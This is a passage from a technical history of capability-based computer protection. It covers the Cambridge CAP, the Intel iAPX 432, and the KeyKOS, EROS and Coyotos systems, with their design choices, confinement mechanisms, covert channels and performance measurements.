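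Wilkes and Needham explain that processes at a third level could not safely use protected procedures from the level above. Suppose a procedure has access to a confidential table but gives its callers only statistics. A user allowed to call it could write his own coordinator and run a process under it that calls the procedure repeatedly. Eventually an interrupt, such as a signal from a device, would arrive while the procedure was running. The machine would then save the processor's registers where the user's coordinator could read them, and they might include figures from the table.

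The leak meant that a coordinator could not pass enter capabilities to the processes below it, even though the user would be searching blindly and the builders worried more about accidents than about spies. Without enter capabilities, those processes had no access to the filing system or other services, and their programmers were hardly better off than with a bare machine. Wilkes and Needham called this "fatal" to the scheme. They saw that storing the state of interrupted processes centrally would prevent the leak, but that was part of a different design, in which one coordinator handled every process.

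The separate resource lists caused trouble even between processes at the same level. A capability that points to entry 9 of one process's list would refer to a different object in another process. A process can send a capability for a segment in a message, but ECPROC has to handle the transfer. The builders had expected most capabilities to pass between procedures within one process, so they made that fast and let transfers between processes be slower.

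Small segments also added overhead, because dividing memory more finely gave the system more segments to fit into main memory and move to and from disk. The programmers sometimes combined objects they would have preferred to keep separate. Creating a protected procedure for every object or action to be protected proved inefficient, so the builders added "software capabilities", unforgeable tokens that a procedure inspects to decide which services to give the caller. Levy reports that the operating system used these for many objects instead of making each one a protected procedure.

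The CAP's builders designed it to enforce least authority but did not fully achieve this themselves. In 1978 D. J. Cook checked the system's permissions and found that many procedures had more than they needed. One cause was SINMAN, the procedure that kept track of permanent objects. It started out simple, but the programmers kept adding functions without separating the rights to use them. By the time they understood the problem, all the programs that used SINMAN worked, and nobody had much reason to change them. Another cause was the G segment, which contained things that many programs did not need.

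Revocation remained impossible in most cases. A user who received a capability could keep it in the filing system, and the person who gave it to him could neither withdraw it nor destroy the object. Wilkes and Needham doubted whether revocation was necessary, and suggested that capabilities that expired at the end of a session might be enough for some purposes.

The software became unexpectedly easy to change. Each protected procedure was a complete program with an explicit list of everything it could use, so programmers could recompile one without affecting the others. They could also turn a procedure into a separate process with only a small change to the code that called it. Needham and Walker report that programmers made protected procedures the normal unit of their work, even for tasks with nothing to protect, such as converting an error number into a message.

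A. J. Herbert, also at Cambridge, applied these lessons to a new design, CAP-3, which ran on the same hardware with a different microprogram. His design, described in an appendix to Wilkes and Needham's book, replaces the separate resource lists with a central table for all processes, much like Plessey's. A capability then has the same meaning everywhere, and the machine no longer has to climb a tree to find a segment. The table also allows revocation. A lender can give out a capability that leads to the object through a special entry, the revoker, and later change the revoker to reduce or remove the borrower's access. The lender's own capability bypasses the revoker, so it still works.

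## The Intel iAPX 432: protected objects built into a processor

In 1975, a year before the CAP came into regular use, Intel began designing a capability machine that it could sell as a set of chips. Intel modeled it on Hydra, Carnegie-Mellon's operating system for a computer made of sixteen minicomputers, and wanted to put a similar system into silicon. William Corwin and Fred Pollack, who co-wrote a 1974 paper on Hydra, later worked on the new machine's operating system.

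Intel introduced the iAPX 432 in 1981. Designing and laying out its three chips took more than 100 person-years, according to *The Intel iAPX 432*, Levy's chapter on the machine. Two of the chips, with over 160,000 components between them, make up the General Data Processor, which runs programs. The third is the Interface Processor, which transfers data to and from devices outside the system. It relies on a conventional processor, such as Intel's 8086, to operate those devices. A system can have up to six processors of the two kinds, sharing one memory.

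Intel presented the 432 mainly as a way to make software cheaper. Intel's *Introduction to the iAPX 432 Architecture* (1981) put software at up to 80 percent of the cost of a computer system and argued that existing processors still followed ideas from the 1950s, when hardware was so expensive that it made sense to leave as much as possible to programs. The 432's hardware therefore did several jobs usually left to the operating system, such as allocating memory and deciding which program runs next. Protection was part of the same plan, because if the hardware limited each module of a large program to the objects it needed, programmers could change one module without fear of breaking the others.

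### Objects and their tables

Intel called capabilities "access descriptors". The first version of the 432 kept access descriptors and data in separate segments, as Plessey and Cambridge had. By the third revision, which Levy describes, each segment had a data part and an access part. The data part extended upward from a boundary and the access part extended downward, each up to 64K bytes. The processor chose the part according to whether the instruction operated on data or access descriptors. A program could copy the bits of an access descriptor into a data part to examine them, but the processor wouldn't accept the copy as an access descriptor. Levy estimates that combining the two kinds of segment halved the number of segments a system needed.

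An access descriptor has 32 bits. It contains two 12-bit indices, and most of the remaining bits record rights. The indices locate an object descriptor, a 16-byte record of the object's memory location, the lengths of its two parts and its type. Each object has only one object descriptor, however many access descriptors refer to it.

Plessey's System Capability Table worked in much the same way, but the 432 had many such tables. Each process usually had its own object table, though several could share one. The Object Table Directory recorded where these tables were. The first index in an access descriptor selected a table from the directory, and the second selected an object descriptor from that table. Each index was 12 bits long, so the system could have up to 4,096 tables of 4,096 objects each, or about 16.8 million objects.

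### Fetching one byte

Suppose a program wants byte 40 of an object that contains a phone book. The instruction doesn't contain the access descriptor itself, but specifies where to find it. At any moment a procedure can use the access descriptors in four objects, its "environments". In this case, the instruction specifies position 3 in environment 1. With invented numbers, the processor then takes these steps:

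1. It reads the access descriptor at position 3 of environment 1. This allows reading and contains the indices 12 and 305.
2. It reads entry 12 of the Object Table Directory, which shows that the object table starts at address 80,000.
3. It reads entry 305 of that table. Each entry takes 16 bytes, so this one is at address 84,880. It shows that the phone book starts at address 200,000 and has 500 bytes.
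4. It checks that byte 40 lies within the 500 bytes, and reads address 200,040.

The processor reads memory four times to get one byte for the program. To avoid most of the extra reads, the chip stores recently used translations in several small caches.

Levy points out that steps 2 and 3 take about as much work as address translation in any conventional system with virtual memory, so the extra work for capabilities is the first read. On the System 250, a program did that work once, when it loaded a capability register, and could then use the register many times. The 432 relied instead on its caches, which were small. Smotherman's *Intel 432 (1975-1985)* reproduces a 1995 post by Robert Colwell, who had studied the machine for his doctoral thesis. Colwell wrote that the address cache had four entries and that a miss led to a search through seven levels of indirection, a longer chain than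 the one Levy describes. Even so, Colwell did not think the addressing explained why the machine was slow.

Intel kept instructions short by making them refer to a position in one of the four environments instead of an object. Identifying one object among 16.8 million takes 24 bits for every operand, while a position can take as few as four.

### What happens in a procedure call

A module on the 432 is a domain object, which contains access descriptors for the module's procedures and data and has a public part and a private part. Suppose a phone book module has two public procedures, one to look up a number and one to look up an address, and keeps the phone book itself in the private part. Other modules receive an access descriptor that covers only the public part, so they can call the two procedures but can't read or change the book directly.

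When a program calls a procedure, the processor creates a context object for the call. The context records the position in the code and has a stack for intermediate results. It also holds access descriptors for the module's domain, its constants, the arguments of the call and the caller's context. The procedure reaches everything through this object, so the context is the top of its C-list.

Even if the caller could use only the public part of the domain, the new context gets an access descriptor for the whole domain, so the lookup procedure can find the phone book. The caller passes arguments by putting them in reserved areas of its own context, and the procedure receives an access descriptor for those areas.

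According to Levy, every call creates a new context, even a call to another procedure in the same module. Procedures in the same module can reach much the same objects, so changing context between them protects very little. Intel mentioned new contexts only for calls between modules, and described branch instructions that jump to another procedure in the same module without changing context. But a branch is a poor substitute for a call because it doesn't record where to return.

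On the first version, the processor also had to allocate memory for the context during each call. Intel later had the operating system prepare a chain of empty contexts for each process, so the processor only had to take the next one. If a procedure needed a larger context than usual, the processor signaled a fault and the operating system provided one.

### References that outlive their objects

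Most objects a procedure creates are temporary. When the procedure returns, the system should be able to reuse their memory and their entries in the object table. But if an access descriptor for one of them remained, it would soon refer to whatever new object occupied the same entry.

Plessey had the same problem with reused table entries, and its garbage collector searched memory for leftover capabilities before it freed an entry. That would be far too slow for objects created and destroyed with every call, so the 432 uses level numbers. A process's level rises by one with each call, and each object gets the level current when it is created. The processor prevents programs from storing an access descriptor for an object in any object with a lower level.

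For example, a procedure running at level 5 creates a temporary list. It can pass a reference to the list to a procedure it calls, which runs at level 6 and will finish first. If the level-5 procedure tries to store the reference in one of its caller's objects, at level 4, the processor signals a fault, because that object will outlive the list. When the level-5 procedure returns, no reference to the list can remain elsewhere, so the system can discard all of the procedure's temporary objects at once without searching for references.

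An object that has to last longer, or that a program sends to another process, comes from a global pool at level 0. References to it can go anywhere, so only a garbage collector can determine when it is no longer needed. The collector can run alongside other programs because the hardware marks an object whenever a program copies an access descriptor for it.

### Type managers without a privileged mode

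A module can hide one phone book in its private part. If it manages phone books for hundreds of customers, each customer needs a reference to his own book to tell the module which one to search. But he shouldn't be able to alter the book directly. MIT's PDP-1 system had handled a similar problem with a six-bit number in each entry capability.

The 432 uses rights amplification, a controlled step that gives the code managing a type more rights to an object than its caller had. The module that manages phone books, which Intel calls a type manager, holds a "type control object" that lets it create objects of that type. When a customer asks for a new phone book, the module creates one, uses the instruction RESTRICT RIGHTS to make an access descriptor that allows neither reading nor writing, and gives that descriptor to the customer. To look up a number, the customer passes it back to the module,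 which executes AMPLIFY RIGHTS with the access descriptor and its type control object. If the types match, the processor produces a new access descriptor with the missing rights. Otherwise, it signals a fault.

The operating system uses the same method to protect processes, ports and other system objects. Like the two British machines, the 432 has no privileged mode. The code that manages processes is special only because it holds the type control object for processes. Programmers can add their own types with equal protection, but they have to get the type control objects from the operating system. The code that issues these objects must therefore be completely trusted, as ECPROC was on the CAP.

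### Processes and processors as objects

The 432 represents each running process and each physical processor as an object. A process object contains what the hardware needs to schedule and run the process, and a processor object records the state of one processor.

Processes communicate through ports, objects that hold queues of messages. A message is an access descriptor, so sending one gives the receiver access to the object it refers to. If a process tries to receive a message from an empty port, the hardware suspends it and leaves it waiting there. When a message arrives, the hardware moves the process to a "dispatching port", where processes that are ready to run wait for a processor. The next free processor takes one and runs it. Software sets the scheduling policy, such as how long a process can run before giving way, and the hardware carries it out.

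An owner can make a system faster by adding a processor and a matching processor object that refers to the same dispatching port. The programs don't need to change, because they don't depend on the number of processors. Colwell called the 432 a bad product but admired its designers' attempt at a "grand unification of computer systems".

### iMAX and Ada

Intel wrote the machine's operating system, iMAX, in an extended version of Ada, a programming language the US Department of Defense had adopted as a standard. An Ada program consists of packages, each with a public specification and a hidden body. Packages correspond closely to the 432's domains, and the 432's level numbers match Ada's rules for how long objects exist.

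Kahn, Corwin and colleagues (1981) gave three reasons in *iMAX* for putting an operation into hardware: speed mattered, security depended on it, or it was complex in a way that special circuits could help with. The operating system, also called iMAX, handled the other operations. For example, sending a message to a port took one instruction, while creating a port took an iMAX procedure. The programmer called both in the same way. Calls to iMAX also looked like calls to any other procedure, so programmers could replace a system service with their own version.

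iMAX applied least authority to its own parts. The module that managed processes had no access to the structures that managed memory. It didn't even have a list of processes. It received a reference to one process whenever it had work to do on it, so a bug could damage only that one. As a result, nobody could ask iMAX which processes were running, a question most operating systems answer by consulting a table. Kahn and colleagues thought that the capability approach perhaps implied that nobody should be able to ask. A complete list would also have kept every process reachable, so the garbage collector could never have removed one.

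Garbage collection caused a problem with objects that represent equipment. If a program lost its only reference to a tape drive, the collector would delete the object and the system could no longer use the drive. iMAX therefore let a type manager request its lost objects before the collector destroyed them. The first release used this only to recover processes. That release also couldn't move segments between memory and disk, which Intel left for the second release.

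### Which choices capabilities required

The features described so far mostly concern objects and protection. The 432 was also unusual in how it did ordinary arithmetic.

The iAPX 432 has about 225 instructions, which can be any length from 6 to 344 bits and start at any bit in memory. Intel gave the most common operations the shortest codes to make programs run faster, reasoning that a computer spends much of its time fetching instructions. But the processor has to interpret the first fields of an instruction before it can determine the length and layout of the rest. Instructions also can't contain constants, so to add 7 to a number, a program has to fetch the 7 from a separate segment.

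The 432 has no general registers, the small, fast stores where most processors keep the numbers they are working on. Each operand comes from memory or from the stack in the context object. One instruction can multiply B by C and store the result in A, but the processor has to locate each of the three through an access descriptor. If the next instruction uses B, the processor has to locate it again, whereas with registers a program could keep B in the processor. The lack of registers therefore causes more capability lookups than protection requires. Plessey's capability machine and Chicago's design both had registers for data.

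*A Programmer's View of the Intel 432 System* (Organick, 1983) describes two schools of processor design. One prefers simple, single-cycle instructions and relies on good compilers to combine them. The other prefers powerful instructions that match the constructs of programming languages and operating systems. Organick placed the 432 in the second school. But designers can add capabilities to either kind of processor, since a machine can check references to memory and still have a simple instruction for adding two numbers.

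The features can be sorted by whether capability protection needs them:

| Feature of the 432 | Does capability protection need it? |
|---|---|
| **Access descriptors kept apart from data** | Yes, or programs could forge them |
| **Checks of rights and length** | Yes, on every reference to memory |
| **Level numbers** | It needs some defense against leftover references, but Plessey used another |
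| **New context for a call to another module** | It needs some way to change the set of reachable objects |
| **New context for a call within a module** | No |
| **Lookup of an access descriptor for each operand** | No, because capability registers can hold the result |
| **Scheduling and memory allocation in hardware** | No |
| **Instructions of any length in bits** | No |
| **No general registers or constants in instructions** | No |

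According to Smotherman, Colwell and his colleagues later listed changes that would have made the 432 faster without weakening its protection, including data registers, wider connections to memory and a cache for access descriptors.

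## Persistent capability systems: KeyKOS and EROS

Tymshare, the time-sharing company whose compiler had overwritten its billing file, wrote a capability system for ordinary IBM mainframes, whereas Intel built capability checks into a new processor. Tymshare's programmers began in 1975, and the system, which became known as KeyKOS, ran customers' applications from January 1983.

*The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Hardy and colleagues, 1992) lists three requirements behind the project. Tymshare wanted to account for each customer's usage more accurately than any existing system could, to keep the service running 24 hours a day, and to let customers who distrusted each other share a machine. The last requirement would be hard to meet if one customer wanted to sell the use of a program without letting the buyers copy it, and the buyers didn't want the seller to see their data.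 Hardy, one of the designers, had thought capabilities "neat and tidy" before the compiler accident, which convinced him that they were necessary.

KeyKOS needed no special hardware. IBM's System/370 machines already had a privileged mode and could restrict a program to certain pages of memory. The kernel, the part of an operating system that runs in privileged mode, could therefore keep capabilities where no other program could alter them. It stayed small because ordinary programs did most of an operating system's usual work, such as managing directories. A later version for Motorola processors had about 20,000 lines of C and could run in 100 kilobytes of memory.

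### Nodes, pages and keys

The designers called capabilities "keys". All the system's storage consists of pages, which hold data, and nodes, which hold keys. This separation prevents forgery, as it did on the Plessey and Cambridge machines. These are the main objects:

| Object | What it is | What a key to it allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Page** | 4,096 bytes of data or code | reading, or reading and writing |
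| **Node** | 16 slots that hold one key each | fetching keys, or fetching and storing them |
| **Segment** | a tree of nodes with pages at the ends | using the pages as memory |
| **Domain** | a program with its registers, memory and 16 slots for keys | sending it messages |
| **Meter** | an allowance of processor time | running until the time runs out |
| **Space bank** | an allowance of storage | obtaining pages and nodes, and returning them |

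A program refers to a key by its slot number. A program starts with no access to a terminal or its owner's files. In *KeyKOS Architecture* (1990), Hardy explains that a user's command interpreter holds a key to the user's directory. The programs it starts don't get that key unless the user explicitly passes it.

Meters and space banks form trees. A department that buys a megabyte of storage gets a bank with 256 pages, and can divide it into smaller banks for its own projects. A bank can also take back everything it has supplied, which makes every key to those pages and nodes useless. This removes a program completely, wherever it has stored its data.

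An owner can revoke access without destroying an object by lending the borrower a key to an intermediate object and later destroying only the intermediate, much as Herbert's revoker worked on the CAP-3. But *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) warns that this may fail if the owner and borrower can exchange keys, because the borrower may have obtained another route to the original object.

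### One message call

Programs use each other's services by sending messages. A message contains a number that usually selects an operation, up to 4,096 bytes of data, and up to four keys. Suppose a payroll program has a key to a sorting service in slot 5 and a key to a list of employees in slot 8. To have the list sorted, it makes a call:

1. The program gives the kernel the number for "sort", tells it to include the key from slot 8, and names slot 5 as the destination.
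2. The kernel finds that the key in slot 5 leads to the sorting domain. If that domain is busy, the payroll program waits in a queue.
3. The kernel creates a "resume key", which allows one reply to the payroll program, and adds it to the message. The payroll program stops and waits.
4. The kernel copies the message to the sorting domain, which now has a key to the list and can sort it.
5. The sorting domain sends its answer through the resume key. The kernel destroys every copy of that key, so the service can't reply twice, and the payroll program continues.

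The sorting domain gains only the keys in the message. It doesn't run with the payroll program's authority, and the kernel doesn't identify the caller to it. The domain can distinguish its clients by putting a different eight-bit number in the key it gives each one, like the six-bit numbers on MIT's PDP-1.

Rajunas and colleagues write that switching from one domain to another takes about 200 System/370 instructions. The kernel never stores messages, so it can't run out of room for them.

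### Saving the whole machine

KeyKOS programs don't open files and save them to disk. To a program, all storage looks like memory, and the kernel moves pages and nodes to and from the disk. Every few minutes it also saves a checkpoint, a record of the state of the whole machine, in one of two areas of the disk:

1. The kernel suspends every domain and searches memory for pages and nodes that have changed. It doesn't use the disk during this step, so the pause is short.
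2. It lets the domains run again while it writes the changed pages and nodes to one checkpoint area.
3. Once it has written everything, the machine will restart from this checkpoint if the power fails. The next checkpoint will use the other area.
4. The kernel gradually copies the saved pages and nodes to their permanent places on the disk.

A program might try to change a page after step 1, before the kernel has saved it. *The Checkpoint Mechanism*, a design document for the KeyKOS descendant CapROS, explains that the kernel marks every changed page "copy on write", so an attempt to alter one produces a new copy and leaves the old version for the checkpoint.

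If the power fails before step 3, the machine restarts from the previous checkpoint. If it fails during step 4, the new checkpoint is still complete, and the kernel can repeat the copying.

The checkpoint includes running programs as well as their data. Suppose a program is moving $100 between two accounts on different pages, and a checkpoint happens after the program has subtracted the money from the first account but before it has added the money to the second. The saved accounts are inconsistent, but the kernel has also saved the program's registers and its position in the code. After a restart, the program continues from that point and adds the $100 to the second account.

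Key Logic, the company that took over KeyKOS in 1985, demonstrated this at the UniForum trade show in 1990. Whenever visitors asked, its staff unplugged a KeyKOS machine that was running Unix programs. Within 30 seconds of the power returning, the programs were running again with the same windows on the screen. Bomberger and colleagues also report that several IBM 4341 mainframes ran for more than three years, through power failures, without a logical interruption of service. They were writing about their own product, but visitors could check the trade show demonstration.

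A restart still loses the last few minutes of work. A bank can't accept that, because a cash machine can't take back the money it paid out in those minutes. KeyKOS therefore lets a program save a page immediately by adding it to the latest complete checkpoint. After a restart, that page is newer than everything else, and the program has to deal with any inconsistency.

In a 1999 email discussion titled *Some very thought-provoking ideas about OS architecture*, the Linux developer Alan Cox questioned whether the method would work for large, busy machines. He challenged its supporters to checkpoint a 300-gigabyte store of Usenet messages that received about 150 articles a second, deleted old ones at a similar rate and served about 8,000 readers. According to the CapROS document, if programs change data faster than the kernel can copy it to its permanent place, the checkpoint area fills up and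 any program that needs to change another page has to wait. So the data would stay consistent under Cox's load, but the server might keep stalling.

### Authority after a restart

When a Unix machine starts, no programs are running. The system has to start each one from a file and decide what it may do based on the account it runs under. Similarly, a capability system that doesn't save its C-lists across a restart needs some way to hand out the capabilities again. Dennis and Van Horn's design relied on identity for this, through the principal's root directory.

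A KeyKOS domain returns from a power failure with the keys it held at the last checkpoint, so the system needs no start-up program that has access to everything and distributes keys. Someone has to decide on the first keys when installing the system. After that, each new domain gets its keys from existing domains.

Users still have to prove who they are when they log on. A user's password connects the terminal to an existing object that holds that user's keys, so the system doesn't need to check identity each time a program opens something.

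The disadvantage of persistence is that restarting the machine doesn't get rid of a program that has gone wrong, because a domain exists until someone deliberately destroys it.

### The factory

The hard case, in which a vendor's program and a customer's data are both secret, requires confinement, which means running the program so that it can't pass information to anyone its user has not authorized. Hardy argued in *Computer security system* (1986), his patent on the KeyKOS solution, that earlier capability systems had not solved this problem. Either the customer gave the vendor's program a key to the data, or the vendor gave the customer a key to the program, so one side could steal from the other.

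His solution depends on separating keys that can only bring information in from keys that could also send it out. Read-only access to a node isn't enough, because a program could find in the node a key that allows writing to some page, and use that key to leave a message there. KeyKOS therefore has "sense keys". When a program fetches a key through a sense key, the kernel first reduces the fetched key to a version that can't change anything. A program can explore a whole tree of nodes this way without gaining a way to write to it. The designers called such harmless keys "sensory". Any other key to something outside the program's own compartment is a "hole", through which information could escape.

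A factory is a trusted object that creates copies of one program and records which holes those copies will have. Suppose a vendor has a secret program for estimating oil reserves, and an oil company wants to run it on secret survey data:

1. The vendor asks a trusted program, the factory creator, for a new factory and receives a "builder's key".
2. With this key, the vendor installs the code and any keys the program needs, such as a sensory key to a table of rock densities. The factory lists any holes among them.
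3. The vendor seals the factory, so that nobody can add a hole later. In return the vendor gets a "requestor's key", which allows its holder to order a copy of the program but not to read the code, and passes it on to the oil company.
4. The oil company gives the requestor's key to a factory of its own. That factory checks whether the vendor's factory has any holes besides those the company permits. The check extends to any other factories that the vendor's program uses.
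5. If there are none, the company orders a copy and provides storage from its own space bank. The vendor's factory creates a new domain, installs the code and returns a key for sending it messages.
6. The company sends the survey data, and the program replies with its estimate.

The program can write only to the oil company's storage and send messages only to the company. The vendor has no key to this copy. The company can't read the code, because its key only lets it send messages.

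Suppose, as in Rajunas and colleagues' example, that the vendor is dishonest and installs a key to its own space bank in step 2, so that the program can copy the survey data into storage that the vendor controls. The key is a hole, so the check in step 4 fails without anyone examining the code, and the company never sends its data. The check would also reject an honest program with the same key, because it depends only on what the program could do.

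Some honest programs need a hole. For example, a program might need to notify a billing service if its vendor charges for each estimate. The company can permit that hole if it trusts the billing service to pass on only the number of estimates.

A dishonest vendor might also try to build a fake factory that always reports no holes. The company avoids this by having its own factory do the checking. When KeyKOS creates a domain, it installs a secret key called a brand. A trusted program can use the brand to confirm where a domain came from before opening it for inspection, which lets one genuine factory recognize another.

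The check covers only the keys a program starts with. If the oil company later gives the program a key to an outgoing network connection, the program can use it to send the survey data to the vendor.

The oil company must also trust the system itself. In 1986 that meant the kernel, which then had 25,000 lines of assembly code, and another 25,000 lines in trusted domains. The main space bank is one of these, because if it gave the same page to two customers, each could read the other's data. (Researchers later tried to prove mathematically that such systems can confine programs.)

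### Leaks through timing

KeyKOS's designers acknowledged a limit to its confinement. A program can send information without any key by affecting how long another program takes. Such an indirect route is called a covert channel.

In the example, the vendor could order its own copy of the program on the same machine. Copies from one factory share the pages that contain their code. The oil company's copy sends a 1 by reading a rarely used page of code, which brings that page into memory, or a 0 by leaving the page alone. The vendor's copy then times its own read of the page. A fast read means 1, and a read slowed by the kernel fetching the page from disk means 0. A program could also signal by keeping a shared service busy or leaving it free.

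Rajunas and colleagues accepted that such channels were possible in theory but argued that the activity of other programs would tend to obscure the signal. They gave no figures for how much information could get through. A slow channel would probably be useless for copying a large survey, but it might be enough to leak a password or the location of one good oil field. They thought that giving programs an artificial clock in place of the real one could close all the channels. IBM had built an experimental machine with such a clock but did not sell it.

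### EROS and the cost of using a capability

Jonathan Shapiro, who co-wrote the 1992 paper on KeyKOS, redesigned the system for PC processors and called the result EROS. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* describes the same nodes and pages, accessible only through capabilities. The implementation took up less than 64 kilobytes, including the checkpoint code.

In *Opinions sought* (2025), an email discussion about a possible book on these systems, Shapiro called some of the changes clean-ups and terminology updates. He also completely reworked how the system first starts and found a few "very dramatic speedups". He designed a new kind of checkpoint that would write changes sequentially to a log, but never implemented it in EROS.

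PC processors, like System/370 machines, have no hardware for capabilities, so the kernel has to avoid repeating work each time a program uses a capability. EROS inherited two methods for doing this from KeyKOS.

The first is to "prepare" capabilities. On disk, a capability contains the disk address of its object. When a program first uses the capability, the kernel finds the object in memory or fetches it from disk, then replaces the disk address with the object's memory address. Later uses go straight to the object. The capability stays prepared as long as both it and the object remain in memory.

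Like Plessey's System 250, KeyKOS has two forms of capability, but it doesn't have to search for leftover capabilities before it reuses a deleted object's space. According to Hardy's patent, each location on the disk has a count, and so does each capability stored on the disk. Suppose a program has a capability for the page at disk address 9,000, with a count of 3. If the owner deletes the page, the kernel destroys any prepared capabilities for it and raises the count at that address to 4. Another customer can then use the space immediately. If the old capability turns up on disk a year later, its count of 3 no longer matches the count at that address, so the kernel treats it as invalid.

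The second method concerns ordinary reads and writes to memory. Processors with virtual memory use page tables to find where each page of a program's memory really is. The kernel fills in these tables from the tree of nodes that makes up the program's segment. In a segment of 256 pages, for example, the top node has 16 slots, each leading to another node with 16 pages. If the program reads address 143,400, the kernel works as follows:

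1. It divides the address by 4,096, the size of a page, and gets page 35, byte 40.
2. Since 35 is 2 × 16 + 3, it goes to slot 2 of the top node and then to slot 3 of the node below, counting from zero.
3. It finds a capability for a page there and checks that it allows reading.
4. It puts the page's location and access rights into the processor's page table and lets the program continue.

From then on, the processor reads that page at normal speed, without involving the kernel. If slot 3 had been empty, the kernel would have sent a message to the segment's "keeper", an ordinary domain that can supply a page or stop the program. If a slot in one of the nodes changes, the kernel has to discard any table entries that depend on it. The kernel doesn't save page tables in a checkpoint, because it can rebuild them from the nodes.

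KeyKOS and EROS avoid the 432's lookup for every operand by using the address-translation hardware that ordinary processors already have. But this hardware can only control access to whole pages of 4,096 bytes, whereas a segment on the CAP could be a single word. To protect an object smaller than a page, a programmer has to put it in a separate domain and access it by sending messages.

Shapiro describes another drawback in *Hardware Coyotos variant?* (2025). Programs normally pass arguments to a subroutine through a stack in main memory, but in KeyKOS that memory can't hold capabilities. This makes it hard to write subroutine libraries that work with capabilities.

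### CapROS and Coyotos

EROS had two successors, CapROS and Coyotos. CapROS continued its design and adapted the checkpoint mechanism, including plans for flash drives, which wear out if a system keeps writing to the same place. Coyotos, Shapiro's own successor to EROS, changed much more of the design.

KeyKOS and EROS built almost everything, including processes, from nodes and pages. Shapiro explains that this made sense in the 1970s, when 100 megabytes was a very big disk. The system divided its disk between nodes and pages at installation, and each extra type of object would have made it harder to guess the right proportions. But building processes from nodes meant that the kernel needed a lot of code to keep a node that was part of a process from being treated as an ordinary node. Coyotos gave processes and memory maps their own types, which made the kernel simpler. It also supported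 machines with several processors, moved most device drivers out of the kernel, and added pages that could hold capabilities.

People who worked on such systems disagree about how hard it was to program them. In the 2025 discussion, Mark Miller, co-author of *Paradigm Regained*, blamed the systems' poor adoption partly on the need to allocate memory explicitly. He had liked this style of programming but became disillusioned when he tried to teach it. Shapiro replied that ordinary applications didn't need to manage memory in such detail, because a few ready-made keepers could do it for almost all of them. But he acknowledged in *ELF keepers* (2025) that much of the work on Coyotos "never made it out into the world", so few outside programmers could have tried his solution.

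Work on Coyotos had stopped by then. In December 2025, Shapiro announced in *Book progress* that he would try to move it to Rust, a newer programming language that prevents many memory errors, and rename it. By February 2026, according to his *Quick coyotos update and question*, the conversion was progressing slowly.

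## Speed: what the measurements show

People generally believed that capabilities made a computer slow, as Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999), in *EROS*, acknowledged before presenting measurements to the contrary. Protection could cost time in several ways:

- **Checks:** each time a program uses memory, the processor has to compare the position with the object's length, and the operation with the program's rights.
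- **Lookups:** the processor may have to read tables in memory to find out where an object is.
- **Domain switches:** when a program calls code with different rights, the system has to replace one set of capabilities with another.
- **Small objects:** the finer the protection, the more objects the system has to create, keep track of and remove.

A capability machine can also be slow for reasons unrelated to protection, such as a poor compiler. Researchers tried hardest to separate the effects of protection from these other causes on the Intel 432, the machine that did the most to damage the reputation of capabilities.

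### The 432 against other machines

In June 1982, Paul Hansen and colleagues at Berkeley published a comparison of the 432 with three conventional machines: Intel's 8086, Motorola's 68000 and the VAX-11/780, a much larger computer from Digital. Intel's *iAPX 186, 286 Benchmark Report* (1982) describes the four test programs. One searched a string of 120 characters for a string of 15. Another found prime numbers with the sieve of Eratosthenes, which crosses out the multiples of each prime. A third solved a packing puzzle, and the last computed the Ackermann function, which calls itself so often that it mainly tests the speed of procedure calls.

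These are the times for the two longer programs, written in Pascal:

| Machine | Puzzle | Ackermann function |
|---|---|---|
| **VAX-11/780** | 11.9 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| **68000 at 16 MHz** | 9.2 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| **68000 at 8 MHz** | 32.5 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| **8086 at 5 MHz** | 44.0 seconds | 11.1 seconds |

The short programs took less than a second. The search took 7.3 milliseconds on the 8086 and 5.3 on the slower 68000. The sieve took 764 milliseconds on the 8086 and 810 on the 68000.

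The 432 was far slower. *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, 1985) reports that it took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX on small programs like these. At that rate, the puzzle would take two to four minutes and the Ackermann function 78 to 156 seconds, roughly 3 to 14 times as long as on the 8086, which the same company also sold.

Such tests measure compilers and memory as well as processors. Intel called some of the 68000 figures suspect because the slower 68000 system took more than twice as long on three of the four programs as expected for its clock speed with fast memory. Its processor sat idle for four clock cycles, called "wait states", during each memory access. This could explain some of the difference, but Intel doubted it could explain all of it.

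Intel also ran the programs on its new 286 processor, which solved the puzzle in 9.2 seconds and computed the Ackermann function in 2.2 seconds. It was faster than both the VAX and the 432 on these two programs. The 286 had memory protection, but Intel ran the tests in a mode that left it off.

The choice of test programs also put the 432 at a disadvantage. Colwell and his colleagues examined three programs of this type, including the Ackermann function, on a simulated 68000. Procedure calls made up 66 to 92 percent of the data moving between processor and memory. They noted that nobody had shown such programs to be typical of real work. Intel had designed the 432 for large programs made of many modules, and its procedure calls were unusually slow, so the tests concentrated on what it did worst.

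### Taking the slowdown apart

Colwell was then at Carnegie-Mellon, where the 432's ancestor Hydra had been built, and at least one engineer suspected the university of defending its own work. Colwell denied this. In a post that Smotherman reproduces, he explained that computer designers never get to build the same machine twice with one decision changed. He therefore used Intel's "microsimulator", a program that imitated the 432 and recorded what it did in every clock cycle, to change parts of the design and estimate the effect of each change.

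The simulator was too unwieldy for large programs, so the study used the small ones on which the 432 had performed badly. The first problem was Intel's Ada compiler, which did almost no optimization. If a program used the same table entry in two successive statements, for example, the compiled code often calculated the entry's location again instead of reusing the first result. It also changed a procedure's environments, the sources of its access descriptors, more often than necessary.

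The processor also spent 25 to 40 percent of its time on the test programs in wait states, waiting for memory. It had only 16 pins for both addresses and data, so it had to send them in turn. Intel's standard development system also had a slow bus, designed more for reliability than for speed. These delays mattered more because the chip had no data registers or data cache, and so accessed memory more often than other processors did.

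The processor spent only 3 percent of its time waiting for the decoder, so the variable-length instructions mattered less than their critics supposed. Colwell and colleagues expected this share to grow if Intel fixed the other problems, because a faster processor would need its next instruction sooner.

The slowdown from protection itself was clearest in procedure calls. Every call created a new context, and programmers could not turn this off. Dhrystone, a test program meant to resemble systems software, would have run 20 percent faster if it had used ordinary calls wherever protection was unnecessary.

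Conventional computers could also have slow procedure calls. Shipman recalls in a memoir that a call on the HP 3000 took 50 microseconds when the machine first came out. Tandem's designers wanted to avoid this defect, and a call on their first machine took 5. The HP 3000 prepared many things that the new procedure usually didn't need, while Tandem left the preparation to the compiler, which included only what that procedure required. The 432 had much the same flaw as the HP 3000, and protection was among the things it prepared unnecessarily.

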